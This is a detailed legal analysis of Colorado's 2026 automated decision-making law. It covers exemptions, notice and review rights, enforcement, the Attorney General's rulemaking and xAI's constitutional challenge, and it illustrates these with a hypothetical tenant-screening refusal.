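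The scope of the fraud exclusion is also unclear. The clause ends with "required under state or federal law", which could limit every activity on its list or only the last few. If it limits only the last few, a screening company might describe much of its product as fraud prevention. A tool that checks for forged pay slips would fit that description, but one that predicts whether an honest applicant will fall behind on rent should not.

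### Insurers, health care, schools and lenders

Insurance is one of the seven fields, but the 2026 law requires little of most insurers in their insurance business. Colorado already has a statute that prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly when they use outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. Insurers subject to that statute automatically comply with the 2026 law when they set prices, handle claims or otherwise practice insurance. Any other insurer must send explanations after adverse outcomes. The 2026 law still fully covers insurers as employers, so an insurer that uses software to screen job applicants has the same duties as any other company.

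Health care has a similarly broad exemption. The main duties do not apply to organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, or to contractors when they serve those organizations. HIPAA covers most doctors, hospitals and health plans. A health-care provider qualifies for the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company based entirely in another state may still have to comply. The law also excludes medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

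Exempt health-care organizations still have a few duties. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and they must follow the ordinary rules when they use ADMT in hiring. If they use ADMT to decide who gets financial assistance, such as discounted care, they must explain its role and tell patients how to correct wrong data and request human review. A hospital could give this information in advance in a general disclosure instead of writing to each patient after a refusal.

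Schools and lenders have no comparable exemption, but they can often use their existing paperwork to comply. A school covered by FERPA, the federal student-records law, may give notice and handle corrections through its existing procedures. A lender that sends a refusal notice under federal credit law does not need to send a second if the first includes what Colorado requires. Because insurance and most of health care are largely exempt, the duties will matter most to employers, landlords and lenders.

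### What developers must provide

A developer must give each deployer documentation covering the software's intended uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, known limitations and risks, and categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them. It must also supply instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and any information the deployer reasonably needs to explain decisions to people. The developer can protect trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds information needed for those explanations.

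The 2026 law also drops the 2024 Act's requirement that developers explain how they tested a system for discrimination. A developer that tests its system and finds a gap in approval rates would probably have to disclose the gap as a known risk, which gives developers a reason not to test. Customers can still insist on testing as a condition of buying the system.

The 2026 law adds a duty for developers to notify deployers, within a reasonable time, of changes likely to materially affect the software's output or intended use. For example, if a tenant-screening company doubled the weight its score gives to past evictions, a landlord's unchanged cutoff of 650 would exclude different people. The company may publish the details in public release notes if it also tells each landlord directly that the notes are available. Routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes do not require notice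 unless they materially affect the output or intended use.

Some companies that build software are not developers under the law. As under the 2024 Act, a bank that builds a credit model only for its own lending does not have to document it, though the bank still has a deployer's duties. The maker of a component is also exempt if another company builds it into covered software without the maker's actual knowledge. A developer is no longer responsible for documenting its software if an unaffiliated party changes the software's intended use.

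### Notice and explanation

Before covered software influences a decision about a person, the deployer must tell them that it uses the software and how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough if people can easily find it where they deal with the company, so a landlord could put a sentence and a link on the application page instead of writing to each applicant.

The more detailed duties begin after an adverse outcome. This includes a refusal, a termination, a material reduction in access, or terms so much worse than similar people received that they are likely to limit access. An applicant who gets the apartment on ordinary terms has no right to an explanation. For one who does not, the deployer has 30 days from the decision to provide:

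- a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it;
- simple instructions for requesting the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and seek human review, and how to use them.

The statute does not expressly require the deployer to give its reasons, although the 2024 Act did. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would restore the requirement. Companies would have to state the principal reasons specifically, and a reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. If the final rules omitted this, a landlord could perhaps comply by telling an applicant that a low screening score led to the refusal, without explaining what lowered the score.

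Deployers may withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the person when they do. They also don't have to disclose anything that would compromise legally required programs against fraud or money laundering. Their notices must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. Deployers and developers must keep compliance records for at least three years. For deployers, that period starts on the date of the decision.

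### Correction and human review

After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for the personal data used in the decision and have it corrected if it is factually wrong or materially inaccurate. The right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant can use the right to correct a false record of a missed payment, but not to dispute how heavily the software weighs missed payments. People will often find mistakes in the model harder to detect and prove than mistakes in the data.

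A person can also request human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the job and have the authority to change the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not simply default to that output. A clerk who confirms a refusal after looking only at the low score does not meet these requirements.

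The phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken this right considerably, because the statute does not define it. The 2024 Act required human review where technically feasible, so expense alone was not an obvious excuse for omitting it. A company might now argue that it cannot afford to have trained staff reconsider thousands of refusals. The August draft would make the company prove that claim with specific evidence and would weigh the cost of review against the harm to the person, among other factors.

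The 2026 law does not let people refuse automated decisions in advance. The Colorado Privacy Act, a separate statute, gives people some rights to opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of personal data to predict things about someone. FPF asked the state to align the two laws' definitions and simplify the overlapping rights, because companies may have to follow both.

### A refused rental application

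Suppose a Denver landlord requires a screening score of at least 650 and, on February 4, 2027, rejects a renter who scored 610. The screening company's file on her mistakenly includes the eviction of another person with a similar name, which the screening program counted against her.

The landlord's use of the score meets each test. The program is ADMT because it processes personal data and produces a score. The decision concerns the lease of a home in Colorado. The score was the reason for the refusal, so it was more than a minimal factor and affected the outcome. No exclusion obviously applies, since the program does more than summarize her application and is meant to predict whether she will be a good tenant, not to detect fraud.

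The landlord might still argue that the score did not materially influence the decision. According to Crenshaw, the October draft lists consistently applied hard cutoffs among the evidence that can rebut the presumption, and this landlord applies a cutoff of 650 to everyone. That argument makes sense for an income limit that a person has set and can check against a pay slip. It is weaker here because the landlord had nothing to compare with the cutoff until the program produced a score.

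The landlord should already have posted a notice where the renter applied. The landlord's explanation is due by March 6, thirty days after the refusal. The statute itself requires the explanation to describe the decision and the score's role in it, and to tell the renter how to find out what kinds of data the program used and where they came from. The August draft would also require the landlord to disclose the score of 610, the data behind it and any factor that led to automatic denial. Crenshaw says the October draft still treats a final score as personal data that the renter can obtain on request. He opposes this because people might use scores to work out how a company's model operates.

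When the renter asks for her data, she sees the eviction and can have it corrected. Under the August draft, her own statement that the data is wrong would be enough if the deployer did not get it from her and has no documents supporting it. She cannot demand that the landlord change the 610 score, because scores are exempt from correction.

The renter can, however, ask the landlord to reconsider the refusal. In the August draft, reconsideration after a correction means repeating the decision process with the right data and sending the person the result. She would pass with a new score of 665 but still fail with 640, in which case human review would be her remaining option under this law. She could offer five years of rent receipts, which the reviewer would have to consider if they were relevant. The reviewer could still uphold the refusal, because the statute doesn't require the landlord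 to waive its cutoff.

The landlord may also reply that human review would cost too much. The August draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when the harm is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", and applies this presumption to a tenant whose landlord has declined to renew the lease. The renter's position is a little weaker than that tenant's, because she has lost only one of several apartments she could apply for and may still have a home. A landlord with three units would have a better argument about cost than one with three thousand.

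Timing may be the renter's biggest problem, because the statute does not require the landlord to keep the apartment vacant and someone else may have moved in by March 6. The August draft would suspend an adverse outcome "where possible" while a correction or review is pending, but that does not help much if the landlord has already signed another lease. The draft also allows up to 45 days to complete a human review.

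The correction may therefore help her more when she next applies for an apartment, but only if it reaches the screening company. Fixing the landlord's copy does not stop the company from sending the same eviction record to another landlord. The October draft would require a deployer that does not hold the data to give the person, within 15 days, a list of every third party that does, with instructions for exercising the person's rights with each. Crenshaw considers this unworkable for companies with many suppliers, and would limit the list to the company that supplied the data directly and allow 45 days. The narrower rule would probably be enough for this renter, because the landlord bought the score from the company that made the mistake. It would help less if that company had copied the eviction record from a data broker that sells to others.

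The landlord has to keep its records of the decision until at least February 4, 2030.

### The two Colorado laws compared

The law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, describes the 2026 law as decidedly narrower than the original. The new law drops most of the duties that applied even without a complaint. It keeps more of the individual rights, but puts new limits on some of them.

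| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Output assists in the decision and could alter it | Output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Narrowed |
| Fields covered | Eight | Seven, without legal services | Narrowed |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Not required | Dropped |
| Risk-management program | Deployers, except exempt small firms | Not required | Dropped |
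| Impact assessment and yearly review for discrimination | Deployers, except exempt small firms | Not required | Dropped |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required | Dropped |
| Public statement on systems and risks | Developers and deployers, except exempt small deployers | Not required | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation | Uses, limits, data and testing for discrimination | Uses, limits, data and instructions | Survives without the account of testing |
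| Direct notice of material updates to deployers | No separate duty | Within a reasonable time | New |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a public posting is enough | Survives |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution and data used | Decision and software's role, with data details on request | Survives in a weaker form |
| Deadline for the explanation | No fixed number of days | 30 days | New |
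| Correction of wrong data | Required | Required, but not for scores or opinions | Survives with limits |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Survives with a different limit |
| Cure period | None | 60 days in most cases | New |
| Division of fault between developer and deployer | No specific rule | By relative fault in discrimination cases | New |

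## Enforcement, liability and the Attorney General's rules in Colorado

The renter cannot sue if the Denver landlord never explains the refusal or ignores her request for a review. Under Colorado's statute, only the attorney general can enforce the duties of notice, explanation, correction and review, and the developer's duty to document its software. The renter can complain to the attorney general's office, which may or may not act.

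A breach of these duties is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. District attorneys and injured consumers can normally bring cases under that act too, but the 2026 law gives the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce these duties and overrides any part of the act that conflicts with it. The maximum fine is probably $20,000 per violation, the figure The Colorado Sun reported for the 2024 Act, because both laws rely on the same penalties.

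### The 60-day cure period

If a violation seems fixable, the attorney general must send the company a notice of violation before suing. The company then has 60 days from receiving the notice to fix the problem.

The statute does not define a cure. A landlord that forgot to post a notice can post one, but a late fix helps less if someone has already lost an apartment. Suppose the landlord misses the March 6 deadline for sending the renter an explanation and receives a notice of violation on April 15. An explanation sent on June 14 might still count as a cure, although the renter would have waited an extra 100 days to learn how to check her data. The attorney general could instead decide that no cure was possible and sue at once, but the statute gives no test for deciding whether a cure is possible.

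The attorney general can also skip the cure period after showing that a company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. "Repeatedly" is open to argument. If a broken email template stops a landlord from sending 200 explanations, the landlord and the state could disagree over whether that is one mistake or 200 violations. When the attorney general discovers a further violation during a lawsuit, the court may reduce the penalty if the company fixes the violation within 60 days of written notice.

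The cure period ends on January 1, 2030. After that, the attorney general may sue over a first violation without warning, even if it was an honest mistake.

The cure-period provision also requires the attorney general to report to legislators each January from 2028. The attorney general must tell them how many lawsuits the office has filed and completed, how many cure periods it has offered, how many companies failed to use them, and how often no cure was possible. Lawmakers will have two reports, from 2028 and 2029, before the cure period and the reporting duty expire together. The figures should help them decide whether to extend the cure period, but will not cover violations the office never learned of.

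### What $46,190 can pay for

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the law in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time position, or two days of work a week. The fiscal year ends on June 30, 2027, so it includes only the first six months of enforcement, along with most of the work on the rules.

The appropriation suggests that legislators expected little extra work, but it does not limit what the office can do, because existing consumer-protection lawyers can also work on these cases. Someone working two days a week could read complaints, send notices of violation and check the replies. A contested case over whether a score influenced a landlord's refusal would cost much more. The state would need the landlord's records, the developer's documentation and probably an expert witness, who could easily cost more than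 the appropriation.

The office also has many companies to watch, since the law has no size threshold and, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, covers nonprofits. Companies do not have to file anything with the state. The 2024 Act would have required them to report discrimination they discovered, but under the 2026 law the office will depend mostly on complaints. People who never learn that software helped reject them have no reason to complain, so a company that posts no notice may be less likely to attract attention than one that posts a poor notice.

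Early enforcement will probably focus on violations that are easy to prove, such as a large employer's missing website notice. A few well-publicized cases could persuade other companies to comply, but they would be a weaker test of whether human reviewers really reconsider refusals.

### Who pays for discrimination

People can still sue under earlier laws. A renter who believes a screening program discriminated against her can bring a claim under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and the landlord cannot defend itself by showing that it followed the 2026 law or that the software made the decision. The 2026 law also preserves claims under consumer-protection and product-liability law.

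The statute expressly allows a court to hold a developer, as well as a deployer, liable in a state discrimination case. This could matter to the renter because the screening company is not her landlord and might otherwise argue that housing discrimination law does not apply to it. She still has to prove discrimination under existing law.

The court must then divide responsibility by relative fault. Suppose the renter wins $100,000. The court finds the screening company 70% at fault, because it counted eviction filings that judges had dismissed, and the landlord 30% at fault, because it noticed the resulting gap in approvals and kept using the score. The screening company owes $70,000 and the landlord $30,000. If the screening company is bankrupt, the renter may receive only $30,000. Under the shared liability that Rodriguez proposed in August 2025, she could have collected the full $100,000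 from either defendant.

This rule has limits. The 2026 law doesn't create joint liability, but it preserves joint liability where existing law already permits it. The rule also covers only claims under state discrimination law, so a claim under the federal Fair Housing Act would follow federal rules. The renter can still sue both companies in one case, which makes it harder for either to blame a company that isn't in court.

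A developer is liable only if its software materially influenced the decision and the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a landlord used a screening company's tenant score to choose a building manager, the company would normally not be liable, and the landlord alone would answer for any discrimination. But the company might still be liable if its sales brochure had recommended the score for hiring, even if the contract prohibited that use, because marketing a use is enough.

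The 2026 law also restricts indemnity clauses, in which one company promises to cover another's legal losses. It voids a clause between a developer and a deployer if the clause protects either from liability for its own part in violating Colorado discrimination law. A large software company therefore cannot use its standard contract to make small landlords pay for its share of the liability, and a large employer cannot use its bargaining power to make a small developer pay for the employer's own discrimination.

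The one exception for developers lets them keep an indemnity that covers uses they did not intend or promote, provided they have met their documentation duties. This may give developers a stronger reason to write proper documentation than the risk of a state lawsuit does. The law allows companies to buy insurance against these claims and does not change their other contract terms. The exemption for health-care organizations does not mention the liability section, so the same restriction appears to apply to a hospital's contracts with software companies.

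### The rules from August to November

The statute required the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on explanations after adverse outcomes and on the rights to correction and review. It also allowed him to adopt rules on when software materially influences a decision, "including presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators".

The rulemaking timetable was short. The Colorado Attorney General's web page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, set a July 13 deadline for informal comments and scheduled the first draft for August 11 and a public hearing for October 26. The office planned to issue a revised draft by September 23 but issued it on October 6. Weiser adopted the final rules on November 19, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. That left companies 43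 days before the law took effect.

Staney discusses the presumption about software's influence. For other subjects the drafts are the best guide, though the adopted text may differ from them.

In its August update, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth said the first draft of the rules would create more work than the statute suggested. Some of the extra work was minor. The Colorado Department of Law proposed that companies send each explanation by two methods where they could, such as email and regular mail, and print it in at least 12-point type.

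Other additions mattered more. If a company rejected a job applicant because of an inference about the person's socioeconomic status, it would have to say so and identify the data behind the inference, such as work history and location. It would also have to describe the part people played in the decision. In one example, an employer explains that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. The applicant could then decide whether to question the software, the interviews or both.

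The August draft also dealt with software that passes through several companies. If a firm built a tenant-screening product on another company's covered software, it would have to obtain the original developer's documentation and make it available to its own customers. A landlord using the product could then learn about a flaw the original developer had documented. Developers that withheld information would have to cite their legal authority for doing so.

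*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a guide from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, warned that a company would violate the disclosure rule if it could not explain how its software had influenced a decision. Employers would have to get that information from developers before buying a product.

### The groups that wanted changes

Business and consumer groups both criticized the drafts. At the October hearing, companies in technology, banking and other industries complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026) gave the most detailed business objections in a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He acknowledged that the October draft improved on the August one but argued that several provisions still went beyond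 the statute.

Three advocacy groups took the other side. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the state to use its rules to close loopholes in the statute. In October, the same groups called the proposed rules a positive step but said deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, told the hearing that "many of the draft rules" would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

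### The presumption of influence

Every duty a deployer has under the law depends on whether the software materially influenced the decision. If a landlord can show that it did not, the renter has no right to notice, an explanation or a review. The presumption is therefore the most important part of the rules.

The October draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and it matched the outcome. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review or consistently applied cutoffs, or with other records made at the time. Fisher Phillips thought the similar test in the August draft would apply to most résumé-ranking and interview-scoring software, and gave the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

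Crenshaw objected that an outcome can match an output without being caused by it, and argued that the draft conflicted with the statute, which requires the output to affect the outcome. He wanted to replace the condition about matching outcomes with a test of whether the reviewer understood the subject, looked at other relevant information, and could approve, change or reject the result.

That legal argument is weaker than his practical one, because the statute expressly permits presumptions and a company can still win by showing that the output had no effect. CCIA had asked for something closer to California's higher threshold. Colorado's statute covers software that only assists a decision, so adopting California's test by rule would probably have contradicted it.

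The consumer groups' general complaint also has some merit here. A rule that accepted a signed checklist would be easy to evade, because a company could train its staff to record an independent review whether or not they carried one out, and an office with little money would struggle to detect this.

The final rule kept the presumption. Staney quotes two conditions from it, that the software produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and that the deployer reviews this output "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence about the person who decided, including what else they looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree with the software. This evidence would be hard to provide for a recruiter who rejected 60 candidates in an hour.

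Neither of the quoted conditions requires the output to agree with the decision. If the final rule dropped that requirement, it made the deletion Crenshaw asked for but also broadened the presumption. The presumption would then cover a recruiter who rejected the candidate the software had ranked first. It should be easy to rebut in that case, since the recruiter plainly did not follow the ranking. For ordinary refusals, many employers may find it cheaper to send the explanation than to collect evidence that they don't have to send one.

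### Data sources and scores

The October draft would have required companies to identify the sources of a person's data by name, including data brokers, courts, schools, former employers and social media companies. It also presumed that a deployer knew where its software suppliers had obtained their data, even if the data had passed through several companies.

Crenshaw asked the state to let companies disclose categories of sources, such as "public records", instead of naming each source. The statute calls for the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data, and he argued that listing categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. But the name of a source, such as a court or a broker, does not tell a renter which category of data it supplied, such as "eviction records". She also needs the name, because "public records" would not tell her where to send a correction.

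His case against the presumption of knowledge is stronger. The statute requires a deployer to disclose these details only to the extent that the developer provides them, so a landlord with an uncooperative supplier should not be responsible for information it never had. A rule could require landlords to ask for the names and pass on whatever they receive, which would help most renters without presuming that the landlord already has the information.

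Crenshaw wanted companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, not the score itself, partly to protect their models. But one renter's score reveals very little about a model, because someone would need many scores, and the data behind each, to reconstruct it. Federal law already requires lenders to disclose a credit score that contributed to a refusal, and credit-scoring companies have stayed in business. Crenshaw's concern about fraud scores is more serious, but the statute's exceptions for fraud prevention already address much of it.

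### Human review

Crenshaw also called the October draft's standards for human review too prescriptive. He reads the statute as requiring only review by a trained person with authority to override the decision.

That reading omits the statute's other conditions, such as considering the evidence and not defaulting to the output, which make a review worthwhile. The Chamber can still object to particular procedures, since a small landlord may not be able to run the same process as a bank.

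For consumer groups, the larger difficulty is the statute's phrase "commercially reasonable", which the attorney general can define strictly but cannot remove.

### More time to comply

The Chamber wanted the rules to apply no earlier than 12 months after publication. As alternatives, Crenshaw suggested a grace period or staged dates that began with human review. He also objected that the department had published no estimate of the rules' cost to businesses. Colorado lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of a proposed rule, but only within five days of its publication.

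In the letter that accompanied the October draft, Weiser's office responded by promising that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use "appropriate discretion" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that the promise was not binding and did not define "egregious" or "intentional." He asked the office to write the policy into the rules and to specify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected ones.

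He is right that companies cannot rely on the promise for long. Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, and term limits prevented him from seeking a third, so his successor will make nearly all the enforcement decisions. The statutory cure period protects businesses better because it binds any attorney general until 2030. Delaying the rules by 12 months would not have postponed the statute, so companies would have spent 2027 following its vague terms without the state's explanation of them.

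The promise could also leave out serious cases. A lender that carelessly fails to send explanations to thousands of rejected borrowers has done a great deal of harm, but perhaps not intentionally. The statute would let the attorney general act against that lender, but if the violations were neither knowing nor repeated, the attorney general would first have to give notice and wait 60 days.

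## The constitutional challenge by xAI and the Justice Department

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Colorado. The company develops Grok, a general-purpose language model. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI asked the court to declare the 2024 Act unconstitutional and to stop Weiser from enforcing it against the company. xAI also quoted Weiser, who had called the Act "really problematic" in August 2025.

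Colorado repealed the Act five weeks later, before any judge considered the claims. The case, *x.AI v. Weiser*, is still open, and an order the parties agreed to in April also restrains enforcement of the 2026 law. xAI will have to amend its complaint to challenge that law.

xAI will also have to show that the 2026 law applies to it. The law excludes general-purpose chatbots unless they are sold for use in consequential decisions. xAI told the court that business customers already used Grok for such decisions and that it was signing up more customers in lending, insurance and housing. Those sales probably bring Grok within the law, and without them xAI would have few grounds to sue.

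### Free speech and the duty of care

xAI argued that its choices in training Grok are a form of expression, like designing a video game, and that users have a right to receive Grok's answers. To meet the Act's duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, it said, it would have to change those choices. One published method, for example, pairs "he worked as an engineer" in the training data with "she worked as an engineer".

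Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to a law that regulates speech based on its content. The state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test. xAI said the Act was content-based because it covered answers about job or loan applicants but not answers about protein folding. It added that the Act's exemption for increasing diversity favored one side of a political argument.

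Colorado's best reply is that the Act regulated decisions about jobs and homes, with only incidental effects on speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the US Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech. The Act also limited a developer's duty to uses the developer had intended and contracted for, so xAI could have restricted its contracts instead of retraining Grok. The reply is stronger for a tenant-screening score than for a general model, because changing a general model for landlords could also change its answers to everyone else.

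Little of this claim survives, because the 2026 law contains neither the duty of care nor the diversity exemption. Some of xAI's examples also no longer apply. The company had complained that the original Act would cover an AI-made spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' schools and grades, but the new law excludes tools that only organize information for human review.

xAI could still attack the clause that lets a court hold developers liable under Colorado's older discrimination law. But xAI told the court that the older laws were a less restrictive alternative to the 2024 Act. In two places it described them as bans on intentional discrimination, but in another it acknowledged that they "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes". It would now have to explain why its own preferred alternative is unconstitutional.

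### Compelled disclosure

xAI's second claim concerned the documents and public statements that the Act required from developers. The result depends largely on which of three tests a court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny** usually applies when a state forces a company to make non-commercial statements.
- ***Central Hudson* (1980)** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
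- ***Zauderer* (1985)** is the easiest for a state to pass. A state may require purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

xAI relied on the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruling on California's requirement that social media companies report on categories of content. The court treated those reports as non-commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that X would probably win. xAI argued that statements about algorithmic discrimination were just as contentious, since scholars disagree about how to measure it. It suggested that Colorado could test AI models itself and publish the results.

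Colorado can answer that developers were telling customers about the products they sold, and that customers needed this information to use the products lawfully. State testing would be a poor substitute, because the state would not know how a particular lender had set up Grok. But xAI had a reasonable argument that the 2024 Act required more than plain facts, since it made developers assess the risk of discrimination and publish how they managed it.

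This claim is the most likely to survive the repeal, but in a weaker form. Developers must still provide documentation to businesses that use their software, but they no longer have to describe their testing for discrimination. Most of the documentation resembles an instruction manual, although listing "harmful or inappropriate" uses still requires some judgment.

### Commerce outside Colorado

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere raised most of the pigs. A state law can therefore be constitutional even if it has large effects in other states. The Court distinguished such laws from those that directly regulate out-of-state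 transactions by people with no connection to the state.

xAI said the 2024 Act was that kind of law, because it protected Colorado residents wherever they were. Suppose a health-care company with no office in Colorado used Grok in a medical decision about a Colorado resident who was visiting another state. xAI, which is based in California, could be liable although everything had happened elsewhere.

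That was a good example, but the Act applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI acknowledged having many registered users there. A court might also have interpreted the Act to exclude such cases instead of striking it down.

The 2026 law largely removes the problem by focusing on access to opportunities in Colorado, so it probably wouldn't cover the visiting patient. But it protects job applicants who live in Colorado, and xAI might object to applying it to a Denver resident seeking a job in Nevada. That challenge would be much narrower than the one xAI filed, and a court could resolve it without blocking the rest of the law.

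xAI also invoked *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The company counted the cost of changing Grok nationwide as the burden. It called the benefits speculative because the legislature had made no findings that AI was causing discrimination.

Colorado could reply that the Act placed the same duties on local companies as on outsiders. xAI pointed out that none of the major developers it listed, including itself, had its headquarters in Colorado, but this also means the state was not protecting a local rival. The *Pike* claim is weaker still against the 2026 law, which does not require anyone to retrain a model.

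### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech.

xAI asked how far back "historical discrimination" went, and whether it included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also objected to "reasonable care" and to the definition of a substantial factor, which included "any content" used as a basis for a decision.

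The objection to "reasonable care" is weak because courts apply that standard in ordinary negligence cases. The definition of "substantial factor" was easier to challenge, but a definition can be broad without being vague.

The 2026 law drops all three phrases but introduces new ones, such as "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable". The attorney general's rules give companies some guidance on them, and the cure period lets most companies fix an honest mistake before the state sues. "Commercially reasonable" limits a duty of deployers, so xAI, as a developer, may not be able to challenge it. "Materially influence" matters more to xAI because it helps determine whether the law covers a customer's use of Grok.

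### Equal protection and the Justice Department

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government intervene in an equal-protection case if the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Weiser did not oppose the request to intervene, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

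The Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The department (2026) argued under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause that the Act both authorized discrimination and compelled it. It did not take up xAI's commerce claims, and Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's complaint does not mention the Act's effects on other states.

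A government that classifies people by race must satisfy strict scrutiny, even if it intends to help a disadvantaged group. The Supreme Court used that test in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) to end race-conscious admissions at two universities. Classifications by sex face a somewhat easier test.

The claim that the Act authorized discrimination concerned its diversity exemption, which xAI said let developers escape liability by building a system to increase diversity. xAI overstated the exemption, which protected only systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers. A program that chose among the applicants would not have qualified, and nobody had to use the exemption. The 2026 law has no such exemption, so this part of the case no longer has a provision to challenge.

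The Justice Department argued that the Act compelled discrimination. It said that because the Act covered unequal impact as well as intentional discrimination, companies would adjust their systems by race or sex until the gaps disappeared. In a passage reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it warned that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

The landlord with the 60-to-36 gap in approvals between white and Black applicants could respond by adding points to every Black applicant's score, which is what the department fears. It could instead stop counting eviction cases that judges had dismissed, a change that treats every applicant alike. The Act did not require the first response, and it did not cover a gap that the landlord could justify.

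Still, a company that cannot find the cause of a gap may be tempted to adjust scores by race. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion test because few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Court ruled that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. It decided the case under federal employment law and left the constitutional question open.

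The 2026 law removes the duty to look for and prevent discrimination. That duty created most of the pressure the department described. Companies can still be liable for disparate impact under older laws. If the department challenged that liability, its argument would also threaten federal employment law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A court could avoid ruling on disparate-impact liability by finding that the 2026 law does not itself require anyone to change a model's output.

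The Justice Department intervened because xAI had made an equal-protection claim, so it might need another basis for staying in the case if xAI drops that claim.

### The order of April 27

On the day the department intervened, the parties also asked the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a revised version of the request three days later. In his *Minute Order* (2026), he considered only the usual factors for pausing a case, such as cost, efficiency and fairness to the parties, and noted that xAI did not object. He made no finding on whether the Act was constitutional.

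Under the order, Weiser may not begin enforcement or open an investigation until the court has ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement while the case continued. The ban covers the 2024 Act and any replacement "enacted during this legislative session". Polis signed the 2026 law one day after the session's last possible day, so a lawyer might argue that the ban does not cover it, but the parties evidently wanted to include the replacement that lawmakers were preparing.

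The text of Chung's order bars Weiser from enforcing the law against any company, although Cooper and colleagues describe the pause as protecting xAI. Weiser's successor will replace him as defendant in January, so the change of attorney general should not end the pause.

The attorney general may not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, so early violations appear to be permanently exempt, even if xAI loses. A judge in California took 47 days to rule on a similar motion from xAI. If xAI filed in Colorado on December 17 and the court took as long, it would rule on February 2, 2027, and the exempt period would end on February 16. The attorney general could not act against a Denver landlord for failing to post a notice before refusing a renter on February 4, but the exemption would not cover the landlord's failure to provide an explanation by the March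 6 deadline.

Companies must still follow the 2026 law from January 1, because the order suspends only the attorney general's enforcement.

### When xAI has to file

Chung gave xAI 28 days to request the injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The period starts after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces or amends it. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) and HR Dive both took this to mean either final rules or a new statute would start the period. On that reading, xAI had until June 11, 28 days after Polis signed the 2026 law.

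On the other reading, the period starts when the state adopts rules implementing either the old statute or its replacement. This fits the wording better because "implementing" can apply to both laws. Cooper and colleagues also understood that xAI would file after the rulemaking.

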